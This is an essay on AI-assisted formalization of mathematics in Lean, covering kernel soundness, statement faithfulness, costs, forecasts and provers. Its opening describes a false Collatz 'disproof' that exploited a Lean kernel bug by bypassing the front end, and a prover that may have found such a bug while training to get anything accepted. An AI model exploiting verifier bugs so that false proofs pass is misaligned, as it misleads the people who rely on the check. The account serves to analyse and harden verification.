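On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no "sorry". The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number N and repeatedly replace it with N/2 when it is even and 3N + 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The proof exploited a bug in the kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and the developers had a fix ready within an hour.

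The bug concerned types defined in terms of other types. For some of these definitions, the kernel builds an auxiliary type, and it left out any parameter that did not appear in any of the original type's fields. The kernel then never checked the expression supplied for that parameter, so a user could supply one that made no sense and derive a contradiction from it.

An ordinary user could hardly have done this by accident, because Lean's front end checks these expressions. An attacker has to bypass it and send the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura calls the bug an error in the implementation, not in the underlying theory. It was no reason to doubt Mathlib, but it meant that a proof from an untrusted source could not be trusted just because it passed the kernel's check.

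Independent checkers are supposed to catch errors like this, but the main one, nanoda, also accepted the false proof. Nanoda is a separate kernel written in another programming language, and the week-old version that checked the proof had an unrelated bug. Its developers had already fixed that bug by the time Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He doubts that storing complete proofs for such checkers is worth the memory, and he thinks Lean puts too much into its kernel.

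Two days later, de Moura had a partial answer. An OpenAI researcher had used a cybersecurity AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This suggests that most mistakes in one kernel aren't in the other, which makes an attack considerably harder. But because the mistakes came from a deliberate search, they don't show that nanoda had ever stopped a false theorem that people believed.

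By October, Lean came with a command that rechecks a project with several kernels. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The official kernel checked that proof, so there is some circularity. Bugs in the compiler could still affect con-leche, so Breitner used AI to translate it into the programming language Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bugs.

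*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how people used con-leche in November to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of primes. Breitner adds that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. The DeepSeek case comes close to being an exception, although that prover may have found the bug by chance while training to produce anything that Lean would accept.

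The new checks don't yet work well for the largest AI-written proofs. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. At that rate, the 13-million-line Fermat proof would take about nine minutes, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. De Moura says the current method doesn't scale to projects of this size, and that external kernels need a more compact file format and a way to recheck only what has changed.

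### The paper can still be wrong

Even a faithful statement and a sound kernel vouch only for the theorem. The argument in the paper may be different from the one in the Lean code, and it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, tested this with the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x ≥ −1

An OpenAI model was given a flawed proof to write in Lean. The proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. If success means that Lean accepts the proof, an AI given a wrong argument will look for a different one. This helps establish whether the theorem is true, but it can hide an error from someone checking whether the paper is right.

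The same thing happened on a larger scale with OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves something weaker. Bastounis and his co-authors don't say that the paper's lemma is false, and the Lean proof evidently works with the weaker bound. But mathematicians can't cite the Lean code as evidence for the lemma as printed.

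They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, which no computer can solve in general. This is a worst-case result, so it has little bearing on ordinary papers, where an editor or a good translator can usually work out what the author meant.

### Is the code worth keeping?

Avigad, Buzzard, Commelin and four colleagues (2026) want AI to help formalize nearly all of mathematics, but they argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that even a correct formalization "is not worth much if nobody uses it". After Math, Inc. formalized the eight-dimensional sphere-packing theorem, the original team tried to clean up the AI-written code. They found this more trouble than it was worth, threw the code away and did the work again, still with plenty of help from AI. Buzzard praised Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem but is continuing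 with his own formalization of a more modern proof, and the seven co-authors think Anthropic's code "probably has little ongoing value".

They argue that nobody seriously doubted these theorems, so confirming them added little. To be worth keeping, the code would have to help people generalize results, connect different areas or find better definitions. They fear that companies will spend millions of dollars on libraries nobody uses, and that this will discourage researchers from doing the job well. They even say that a bad formalization is worse than none. That claim seems too strong, since the sphere-packing team discarded the bad one, but it would be true if a bad formalization made it harder to get funding or credit for a good one.

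Nobody seriously doubted the classification of finite simple groups, yet Axiom's agents found a false step in Walter's 1986 proof. This is a good reason to care about correctness, but it supports formalizing proofs more than keeping the code. Mathematicians can read the repair in an ordinary paper, which they would still have if Axiom deleted all the code.

Correctness matters more when AI wrote the original proof. Axiom argues that formal verification becomes essential once AI produces arguments faster than people can inspect them. Avigad and his co-authors accept this for Navier–Stokes, where they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible but see little doubt about the result. OpenAI's October papers are weaker evidence. The three it withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code, and it withdrew none of the 290 or so that did. But if those had failed at the same rate, only about two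 would have been withdrawn, so the absence of withdrawals could easily be luck.

Researchers have begun to change how they publish. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes people using a Lean proof as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back one of his results on fluid equations because the Lean check had not finished. Taylor (2026) uses Lean to improve his research, and his *Lean for the working mathematician* gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers.

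If authors do this before submitting, referees should have fewer errors to look for, which is what Bernstein wanted. The evidence so far covers what authors do, not whether journals have become quicker. A referee would still have to compare the paper with the Lean code, or read the argument as before.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a different objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority. Mathematicians learn by trying to refute a claim. Someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle three times soon sees why that is impossible, and a certificate doesn't give them that understanding. This is a good reason to keep reading proofs, though mathematicians have always cited theorems whose proofs they never studied.

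Axiom disputes that AI-written code has to be throwaway. It calls its formalization of the Stacks Project the largest integrated, reusable library of formal mathematics ever built. The code carries the Stacks Project's permanent tags, which make reuse easier because users can look up the text behind each piece. But the library was only a month old in early December, and the strongest evidence that it is reusable would be people outside Axiom building on it. There is already some evidence that AI systems can reuse AI-written code. The classification run built on another project's code, and its final statement relies on definitions in Tau Ceti.

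AI systems may also tolerate clumsier code than people do. Avigad and his co-authors want libraries that help mathematicians think, and clumsy definitions make that harder. An agent that only needs a lemma to be true can build on clumsy code, at least until duplicated definitions become incompatible, as they did for the company in the invented example, where every proof had its own definition of a manifold.

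Old proof code becomes less valuable as the cost of formalization falls. If agents can formalize Fermat's Last Theorem again in 30 hours, mathematicians can keep the statements and definitions and have agents rewrite the proofs whenever the library changes. Bad definitions would still be harder to fix than bad proofs, because every theorem that uses a definition may have to change with it.

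## Is formalization routine now, and which forecasts were right?

By December 2026, a mathematician with a $200 subscription and some practice in reading Lean could often get a paper formalized in a few days. Few mathematicians did this, and nobody seems to have tested AI on a random sample of papers. So formalization is routine on some of the four readings but not others.

### What the mathematician still does

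In the fall of 2025, Mitchell Taylor took a Lean course that a fellow postdoc, Jaume de Dios Pont, taught at ETH Zürich. Taylor thinks he was probably the worst student in the class. He estimates that about ten hours of class time were useful, and that was enough for him to check later that AI had formalized his papers correctly. In February 2026, de Dios Pont suggested using language models for formalization, and within a month they had two of their joint papers in Lean. The work was hard at that stage, and the code was very poor. By November, more than a dozen of their colleagues had verified papers too, including Lukas Liehr, who had never used Lean before March.

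The instructions that Taylor recommends are by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Install Lean and a coding agent, a program that lets a language model edit files and run commands.
2. Learn to read statements in Lean.
3. Give the agent the paper and a basic set of prompts.
4. Check that the theorem it proved is the intended one, and that Lean really verified it.
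5. Tidy the code for other people to look at.

Few of these steps take any programming skill. Muñoz-Lahoz wrote *Autoformalize your Math* for people with no serious experience of computers, and it starts with how to use a terminal. The mathematician's main job is the checking in step 4. To practise this, Taylor's group asked a language model for two Lean versions of the same theorem, one taken from Mathlib and one with a subtle mistake, and tried to spot the mistake.

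Liehr and colleagues offer the basic prompts for papers under 150 pages that are self-contained except for material already in Mathlib. Many papers cite theorems that Mathlib lacks, so they aren't self-contained in this sense.

Some decisions also need the author's input. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) describes a system that stops and asks the author whenever a statement has more than one possible reading. When it finds a gap, it proposes a repair in ordinary mathematical language, which the author can accept, decline or redirect. This is easier for authors who don't know Lean, but they have to trust the system's description of its own code. The approach doesn't help someone who wants to formalize a paper whose author has died.

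In terms of access, formalization is routine for mathematicians willing to spend about ten hours learning to read Lean, but not yet for those who want to hand over a paper and trust whatever comes back.

### Time and money

The best figures on time come from the mathematician Scott Armstrong's *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026). He and his collaborators formalized several major theorems and papers in about three weeks. Formalizing one of these, his 145-page paper with Vlad Vicol, took about 36 hours and produced 270,000 lines. At Hales's old rate of a week per page, it would have taken one person almost three years.

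Armstrong recommends a $200 subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, ideally both. He puts the written sources in a folder and tells one agent to manage the project. If there are several known proofs, other agents first work out which is easiest to formalize, then write a blueprint. The managing agent then maps the dependencies between statements, writes the most important ones in Lean and prevents any agent from changing them. Up to twelve further agents write the proofs. Most run on a cheap model that gets about 80% of the work right, and agents on stronger models fix the rest.

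Two subscriptions cost $400 a month, or about $27 per paper if each paper takes two days and the subscriptions are used for nothing else. Even someone who formalized one paper a month would pay only $400 for it. Armstrong's real costs are higher because he has several subscriptions and runs the agents on a server with many processors. The subscriptions may also be priced below what they cost to provide, as may those Urban used for the topology textbook.

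*AutoformBench*, a benchmark that Meta researchers published in November (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), allows a comparison at standard prices. Nine models each tried to prove 341 advanced theorems in Lean, with a limit of $200 per theorem. The 3,069 runs cost $125,606, or about $41 each, and unsuccessful runs account for more than 60% of the total. Formalizing a paper with several such theorems could therefore cost a few hundred dollars. Arnal and colleagues reasonably consider this too expensive for the whole literature, but a single author can usually afford it for one paper.

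Not everyone can use AI to formalize a paper. In May 2026, a graduate student at the University of Washington used Claude Opus 4.7 to formalize a paper on rounding errors. According to UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), the student used so many tokens that the job would have been impossible without a Claude Max subscription, which someone else paid for.

Still, formalization is now fast enough to count as routine. A day or two of computing is well within Bernstein's few weeks per paper, and short enough to finish before refereeing starts.

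### How many papers can AI formalize?

Coverage is much harder to judge, because Armstrong and Taylor chose what to formalize. The largest collection of papers with a known total is OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026. About 45% of its 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena. Buzzard's count of 290 includes about 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem. Excluding them leaves about 252, or 35% of the manuscripts.

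This doesn't mean that AI can formalize only 35% of papers. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published while some formalizations were still incomplete, so the figure partly depends on when OpenAI stopped. A model also wrote these papers, and its own arguments may be easier or harder for it to formalize than people's arguments. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, published the day after the release, Marcus (2026) complained that outsiders knew nothing about the procedure or the failure rate. He was referring mainly to how the model found its proofs, but the complaint also applies to the Lean code, because outsiders can't tell whether the model tried to formalize the manuscripts that have no code.

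The closest thing to the Marcus–Brundage test is *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026), an experiment at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It ran one system on twenty published papers in mathematical optimization, from a 5-page paper published in 1983 to a 43-page paper published in 2023. For each paper, the system extracted every definition, lemma and theorem from the PDF, stated them in Lean, had a separate agent compare each statement with the original, and then proved the lemmas and theorems. All twenty projects compiled with no proofs missing.

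Four experts then compared the Lean statements with the papers, two experts to each paper. They judged 473 of 494 items faithful, or 95.7%. Thirteen papers had no discrepancies, and four papers had most of them. (The counts for the individual papers add up to 497 items and 24 discrepancies, so one of the totals must be slightly off.)

Lean can't detect when a formal statement differs from the original claim, as one of the failures shows. According to a remark in one paper, the solution of a certain equation converges strongly if the function being minimized has the Kadec–Klee property. The system's version left out the solution entirely, and instead assumed the Kadec–Klee property and concluded the same property. The checking agent approved this statement, and Lean accepted its one-word proof.

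Whether this result counts as a pass depends on the rules. Manifold's market requires 75% of proofs, and 95.7% is far above that. Marcus and Brundage's bet requires twenty papers out of twenty, and on a strict reading the system managed thirteen. With a 65% chance on each paper, it would get a perfect score about once in 5,500 attempts. On a lenient reading, a mistake in a side remark wouldn't matter, and the score could be much higher. Bai and colleagues repaired every discrepancy by hand afterwards, and it isn't clear whether the bet's allowance of ten person-weeks covers such repairs.

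This test differed from the bet's. The bet requires papers from different areas, while Bai and colleagues chose papers on closely related methods in one field. They also had AI formalize part of a standard textbook first, to supply the background. That resembles the bet's condition that the background must already be in a library, but an experimenter who knows which papers are coming can build the library to fit them. Nobody appears to have run the bet's twenty-paper test, and the judges don't have to decide until the end of 2027.

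The Meta benchmark gives some idea of which fields lag. Its theorems come from 24 sources, mostly lecture notes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved 281 of the 341, or 82%. These are its results for some of the sources:

| Source | Theorems | Proved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional statistics | 25 | 100% |
| Submodular functions (optimization) | 15 | 100% |
| Complex variables | 12 | 100% |
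| Stacks Project | 32 | 97% |
| Number theory | 24 | 75% |
| Lie groups and Lie algebras | 28 | 64% |
| Algebraic topology | 16 | 63% |
| Elliptic curves | 27 | 41% |

Arnal and colleagues think the subject matters less than how much background the model has to build before proving the theorem. If so, some of these gaps could close quickly. The agents in the benchmark had only Mathlib and no internet access, so they could not use the theory of elliptic curves that Anthropic's agents had written for Fermat's Last Theorem.

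The 82% is not an estimate of coverage either. Experts wrote all the formal statements, so the test leaves out the part of formalization where mistakes are hardest to catch. The researchers also picked theorems that go beyond Mathlib, but not too far. Having the written proofs barely helped the models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proved 204 theorems with the textbook and 200 without it, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash proved 136 with it and 133 without. For well-known theorems, translating a proof has become almost the same task as finding one, but this doesn't extend to a new paper, whose argument can't be in the training data.

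The Annals Challenge may make a better test possible. This project, listed in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026), aims to state the theorems of the *Annals of Mathematics* in Lean without proving them. With faithful statements for every paper in a journal, someone could draw papers at random and count those whose theorems an AI can prove. The *Annals* is one of the most selective journals in mathematics, so an AI would probably score lower on its papers than on ordinary ones.

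The evidence so far supports a high success rate in optimization and parts of analysis, but it is too thin to give a rate for mathematics as a whole. In terms of coverage, I think formalization is probably routine in some fields.

### Possible, but still uncommon

AI can formalize far more mathematics than people actually formalize. Nobody seems to have measured the share of new papers that come with a formal proof. More than a dozen verified authors is a lot for Taylor's area of analysis, but very few for the whole profession. Armstrong finds that people believe him less the more he insists that formalization is easy.

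Disbelief should fade as more people try it. The lack of reward that Wiedijk described may last longer, even though formalizing is now much easier. Taylor says formalizing helps him while a paper is still in progress. A long paper on differential equations may have five or six parts that must fit together at the end, and verifying each part as he goes lets him take more risks with the others.

Producing reusable formalizations is not routine, and many authors aren't aiming for it. Liehr and colleagues treat verifying a single paper and building a library as separate jobs, and care about code quality only when building a library. Muñoz-Lahoz put the core theory of Banach lattices, a branch of analysis, into a shared library within two months and then taught others to contribute.

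### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Target date | Criterion | State in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy, by 2023 | 2026 | AI matches or beats the best mathematicians at solving problems | AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis | Met |
| Tao, 2023 | 2026 | AI with proof checkers is a trustworthy co-author | Some mathematicians work this way | Met, loosely |
| Tao, about 2024 | about 2029 | AI helps formalize a proof that a mathematician explains | AI can often work from the paper alone | Met early |
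| Borcherds, about 2024 | none given | AI is close to formalizing a lot of mathematics | It has formalized a lot | Met |
| Borcherds, about 2024 | about 2034 | AI overtakes people at research | Ahead on some famous problems | Open |
| Buzzard's Fermat plan | 2029 | Reduce the theorem to results of the 1980s | AI agents formalized the whole proof | Met early, by others |
| Urban, 2014 | 2034 | Automated methods prove 80% of Mizar and Flyspeck on the same hardware | 58.4% of Mizar by 2021 | Open |
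| Urban, 2014 | 2039 | Computers parse half the main statements in master's-level textbooks | AI has formalized whole textbooks, with proofs | Met early |
| Urban, January 2026 | end of 2026 | Most reasonably written textbooks and papers autoformalized | Only a small share | Missed |
| Cockx's Manifold market | start of 2025 | AI formalizes five recent results without help | Gauss worked from a paper alone in 2026 | Missed |
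| Manifold's 75% market | 2029 | AI can formalize 75% of that year's proofs | The papers don't exist yet | Open |
| Metaculus | before 2030 | AI can formalize arbitrary proofs | 95.8% in August 2026 | Open |
| Marcus–Brundage | end of 2027 | Twenty papers out of twenty | No known attempt | Open |

Several of these verdicts are debatable. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and adds that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Szegedy's forecast was about solving problems, so it seems fair to count it as met, though someone who thinks a great mathematician must also choose the problems would consider it undecided. His forecast also implied formalization, and that part came true on cost and, for most purposes, on access.

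Urban's hedged forecast for 2026 is wrong. He wrote that "we will get" most textbooks and papers autoformalized, but with under four weeks of the year left, most papers have no formal version. If he had written that AI would be *able* to formalize most of them, the forecast would be open to debate and perhaps correct. In Cockx's market, the event did not happen by the deadline, so the traders who gave it a 15% chance forecast well.

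Buzzard's plan was a schedule for people, so it is a little unfair to score it as a forecast about AI, but it is a good record of what an expert thought the work involved. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) reports that the plan came with a five-year grant of about £934,000.

### Why the dates were wrong

Forecasts based on human labour were too late because they assumed that people would have to write the missing library, but agents could do it. The sceptics' estimates of the amount of work weren't far off. At Wiedijk's rate of 2.5 person-years per megabyte and 40 characters per line, the 16 million lines of Axiom's Stacks Project would have taken about 1,600 person-years. Even if nine-tenths of those lines are padding, the rest would have taken about 160.

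The Meta benchmark shows this on a small scale. In GPT-6 Astra's 281 successful solutions, supporting definitions and lemmas make up 94% of the code that the proofs rely on, and 73% of the solutions introduce new definitions. The missing definitions that Kontorovich cited were a real obstacle in 2025, but they stopped being a reason to forecast a late date once AI systems could write the definitions they needed.

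People, including heavy users, also tended to judge future AI by the AI they had just used. In January 2026 Litt put the models at about the level of a contest problem. By May, an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős, as the newsletter writer Alberto recounts. Litt has since conceded his bet about AI-written papers, more than three years early (Be Giant, *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*). Armstrong finished a large AI-assisted formalization in April and still didn't expect to be formalizing his own articles by the end of the year. Buzzard says he probably wouldn't have believed Taylor's account if someone had shown it to him in 2024.

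Money is a less obvious cause. One trader in Cockx's market thought in 2024 that the main obstacle was that no organization had seriously tried. Organizations have since tried, with much more funding. Asher notes that the start-up Harmonic raised $75 million in 2024 and $120 million a year later, and that Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026. Forecasters who extrapolated from the effort of 2024 would have missed this increase even if they understood the technology perfectly.

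The optimists' misses have a different cause. Urban's formalization of a textbook for $100 was good evidence that formalization had become affordable, but most papers will have formal versions only if people also want them and run the agents. Traders in Manifold's related markets seem to have allowed for the difference between formalization being affordable and people actually doing it.

The most successful arguments were about what would happen once a machine could do both the reading and the writing. Szegedy's 2020 argument is the clearest example, and Urban's argument from price was right about feasibility in many fields within months. Urban's older method, extrapolating the success rate of automated provers, gave dates that now look late because a different kind of system overtook those provers. Borcherds's comparison with chess was right about the direction. While they were still postdocs,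 Taylor and de Dios Pont guessed that AI would be good at coding before it was good at proving theorems, and that formalization might therefore come early. They learned Lean because of this guess, though Taylor wrote it down only after it had come true.

These conclusions rest on only four forecasts in the table, those whose target dates have arrived or are about to: Szegedy's, Tao's for 2026, Urban's for 2026 and the one in Cockx's market. Two of the four were met. If the four were independent, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

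The later dates can't simply be added to the count, because a forecast for 2039 can already have come true early but can't yet have failed. Scoring the table today therefore makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they were. The errors also aren't independent. Buzzard's plan, Litt's bet and Tao's date of 2029 were all too late because coding agents improved faster in 2026 than almost anyone expected, so they are closer to one error than to three. Szegedy may have understood the problem better than the others, or, with so many forecasters, his date may have been right by chance.

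## Does routine formalization depend on general models?

Companies trained general models for many kinds of work, including language, coding and reasoning, and these models turned out to be good at formalizing. Anthropic used one for Fermat's Last Theorem, and Armstrong formalized a 145-page paper with ordinary subscriptions. This is closer to the reverse of what Szegedy expected in 2020, which was that training a system to formalize mathematics would eventually teach it to reason in general.

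It is less clear whether a specialised prover, trained mainly to write formal proofs, could have done the same without a general model. Some provers beat general models in 2024 and 2025, and formal training still makes proofs cheaper. But most leading provers started as language models, so there is very little evidence about what formal training could achieve alone.

### What formal proofs can teach

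Formalizing a paper takes at least six abilities: reading the paper, recovering the steps it leaves out, choosing definitions, writing and debugging code, searching a library, and coordinating a long project. A system could learn some of these from formal proofs alone, but formal proofs contain almost nothing about the others.

Writing and debugging code is the easiest to learn this way. Lean rejects a bad attempt with an error message, so a system can practise on as many problems as anyone can supply. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the messages help, using 1,000 gaps that people had left in real Lean projects. Claude Opus 4.5 filled 15.4% of the gaps with 32 separate attempts at each, and 27.1% with at most 16 attempts when it could see the errors from earlier ones.

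A system can also learn from formal text how to search a library. Urban's automated provers did so without knowing any English. Newer systems search in ordinary language too. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a cheap agent first checks whether Mathlib has the needed lemma and writes a memo with exact statements, and only then does an expensive agent attempt the proof. (Searching can also be a distraction. On one of the SorryDB tasks, Gemini Flash 3 kept looking for a lemma when it only had to unpack a definition, and it succeeded when it had no search tool.)

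Reading ordinary mathematical prose is at the other extreme, since a library of formal proofs contains little of it. Yang and colleagues explain that language models eased the shortage of paired formal and informal texts that Urban had described in 2013, because the models could write such pairs or translate without special training.

A prover can search for a missing step if it is short, but if the author was relying on something that specialists know, the system has to know it too. In several of the excerpts Anthropic published from the agents' reasoning in the Fermat run, an agent is trying to remember the literature. One agent needed a class number, which counts certain algebraic objects, and first recalled it as 1. A standard formula gave 5/12 for a sum with one term of the form 1/n for each object, and no single term equals 5/12, so there had to be more than one object. The agent then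 remembered that there are exactly two, which fits because 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12.

The agent's memory was wrong, but it knew enough of the surrounding theory to notice the mistake. It is very unlikely to have learned this kind of half-remembered knowledge from Mathlib.

A system could learn the style of good definitions from Mathlib, but the kernel doesn't check whether a definition is the intended one. Early systems were weak at writing definitions. In *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (Poiroux, 2025), Lean users who had gone through Gauss's proof of the strong prime number theorem counted about thirty definitions, all basic. They found no use of the two commands that people normally use to describe new kinds of mathematical object. Jason Rute, one of the users, thought that a project with many definitions, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, would be "a very different beast". Eleven months later,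 Anthropic's agents were defining modular curves and Hecke algebras.

Formal proofs are least useful for learning coordination, because a finished proof doesn't record how people planned it. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single agent fails on a research paper. The agent fixes one part of the proof by breaking another, is overconfident when it judges its own work, and can't get back to the target theorem after drifting away from it. The paper's system splits the job among four kinds of agent. One writes the plan, another only compares the target statements with the intended ones, others each prove a single lemma, and the last repairs the plan.

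The system formalized all seven target theorems of two recent papers, proving 258 lemmas and theorems along the way. Harmonic's prover Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. The two systems may differ in many ways besides coordination, so the result doesn't show that coordination alone explains the gap.

Ordinary software can do some of the coordination. In LeanMarathon, fixed rules limit what each agent may edit, and a program rejects any change that doesn't compile. But planning also requires knowing which parts are hard. In the Fermat run, one agent had marked a lemma as a few days' work. On the fourth day, another agent noticed that the lemma's proof depended on Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. No formal library would have contained that information.

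### What the systems started from

Letson and colleagues list Aristotle, Axiom's prover and ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 among the provers based on large language models. They describe three open provers, Kimina, Goedel and DeepSeek, as general models that researchers fine-tuned to prove theorems.

Axiom, the company behind AxiomProver, starts from off-the-shelf models, preferably open-source ones that can already code and handle ordinary language, according to ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* (2025), a summary of an interview with the company. It trains them further on Lean and then uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts proofs and learns from whether Lean accepts them. Harmonic also relies on practice with feedback from Lean, using synthetic problems that it generates, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor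 Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About*.

Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B* states that the French company's free prover, Leanstral, belongs to its general Mistral Small 4 family. The prover accepts images as well as text, which a system designed from scratch to write Lean would hardly need.

It is less clear whether Gauss depends on general models. Lean users guessed in 2025 that it was mainly a harness around existing models, meaning software that gives them tools, memory and a division of work. Math, Inc.'s public tool does work that way. According to SourcePulse's *OpenGauss by math-inc*, it needs access to Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The company's internal system could still be different.

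In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tools for running Lean, searching its libraries and consulting other models, and did no training.

| System | Starting model | Formal training | Harness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Language model | Reinforcement learning in Lean | Tree search over proof steps | Silver-medal level, 2024 Olympiad |
| Aristotle | Language model | Practice with Lean feedback, synthetic problems | Step-by-step proof search | 10 of 12, Putnam 2025 |
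| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Language model | Large-scale reinforcement learning with Lean | Model learns to call tools | 11 of 12, Putnam 2025 |
| AxiomProver | General models, preferably open-source | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Several models that keep splitting goals | 12 of 12, Putnam 2025 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | Mistral Small 4 family | Further training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Coding agent | 587 of 672, PutnamBench |
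| Gauss | Existing models, by users' guess | Little or none, by users' guess | Agents with a blueprint or a paper | Sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | None added | Claude Code with Lean tools | 12 of 12, Putnam 2025 |
| Fermat run | General research model | No separate prover | Claude Code agents on Prove2Me | Fermat's Last Theorem |

The results aren't directly comparable. Putnam problems fit on a page and come with a formal statement, so they test little besides writing proofs. The research formalizations don't settle the question either. Gauss and the Fermat agents seem to depend little on formal training, and both completed very large projects. But Axiom, which trains its models on Lean, formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a larger project with more than three times as many lines as the Fermat proof.

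Anthropic says the Fermat model is roughly at the level of Claude Fable 5.1, a general-use product. That makes the run the clearest case of a general model doing research-level formalization. The run doesn't show how much a specialised prover would have added, because Anthropic did not run the project with one.

### The same Erdős problems with and without AlphaProof

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is Google DeepMind's *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026), which compares four agents built around the same general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

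In the basic agent, Gemini edits a Lean file, Lean returns any errors, and Gemini tries again. When a session ends without a proof, Gemini adds notes on what it learned, and a new session starts from there. A second version can also send individual lemmas to AlphaProof. A third keeps a shared pool of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model compares and ranks them, and Gemini builds on the better ones. The full agent has both additions.

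The researchers ran the full agent on 353 of Paul Erdős's open problems that already had formal statements, and it solved nine. One of the nine shows how the models divided the work. It concerns sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, …) and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, …). The question, open since 1996, was whether the share of whole numbers up to N that are such sums stays above some fixed positive level as N grows.

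Gemini guessed that the answer was no and sketched a proof with four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes but failed on the fourth, which contained most of the difficulty. Gemini then split that lemma into smaller ones. One finds powers of 3 and 4 that lie close together, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256, and another shows that the sums leave gaps at such places. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved every lemma in Gemini's argument in under three minutes.

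Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried the simpler agents on the nine solved problems. The basic agent solved all nine. It cost two to five times as much as the full agent on two of the harder problems, including the one about digits, but only about half as much on the rest. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic loop with two smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine.

So solving these problems required a strong general model but not AlphaProof. The specialised parts saved money on the hardest problems but added unnecessary cost on the others. The researchers chose the elaborate agent because simple loops did poorly on competition problems when they were planning the project, and they think its remaining advantage may shrink as general models improve.

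The comparison favours the full agent because it uses only the nine problems that agent had solved. That makes the basic agent's perfect score more impressive. But nobody ran the basic agent on the other 344 problems, so we don't know whether it would have solved more or fewer overall than the full agent.

Each solution cost a few hundred dollars, but that excludes the failed attempts. If all 353 attempts had cost $300 each, the total would be about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. The $300 figure is an assumption, and the failed attempts probably cost more than that.

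The test also measures how well the agents discover proofs rather than how well they formalize papers. AlphaProof might do better with a written proof to follow, because most of the gaps it had to fill would be small. The part of the project closest to translation involved 492 conjectures about integer sequences. Gemini wrote the formal statements, and the agent had to check each definition by proving that it gave the right first few terms. People confirmed that 44 of the conjectures the agent proved were correctly stated and new.

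Success rates on open problems go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) collects 68 especially difficult Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, and AI systems or people have already solved 17 of them. Researchers have also started to use less elaborate systems. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests models on the same kind of integer-sequence conjecture with one simple loop and three tools.

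### A coding agent on the Putnam

Numina-Lean-Agent is a better test of how far a general coding agent can get without AlphaProof or a similar system. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, before the Putnam on December 6, so the model can't have seen the problems in training. Liu and colleagues also blocked internet searches.

| What the agent could use | Problems solved, out of 12 |
|---|---|
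| Lean and library search | 4 |
| The same, plus proofs in ordinary language | 11 |
| The same, plus subagents for separate lemmas | 12 |

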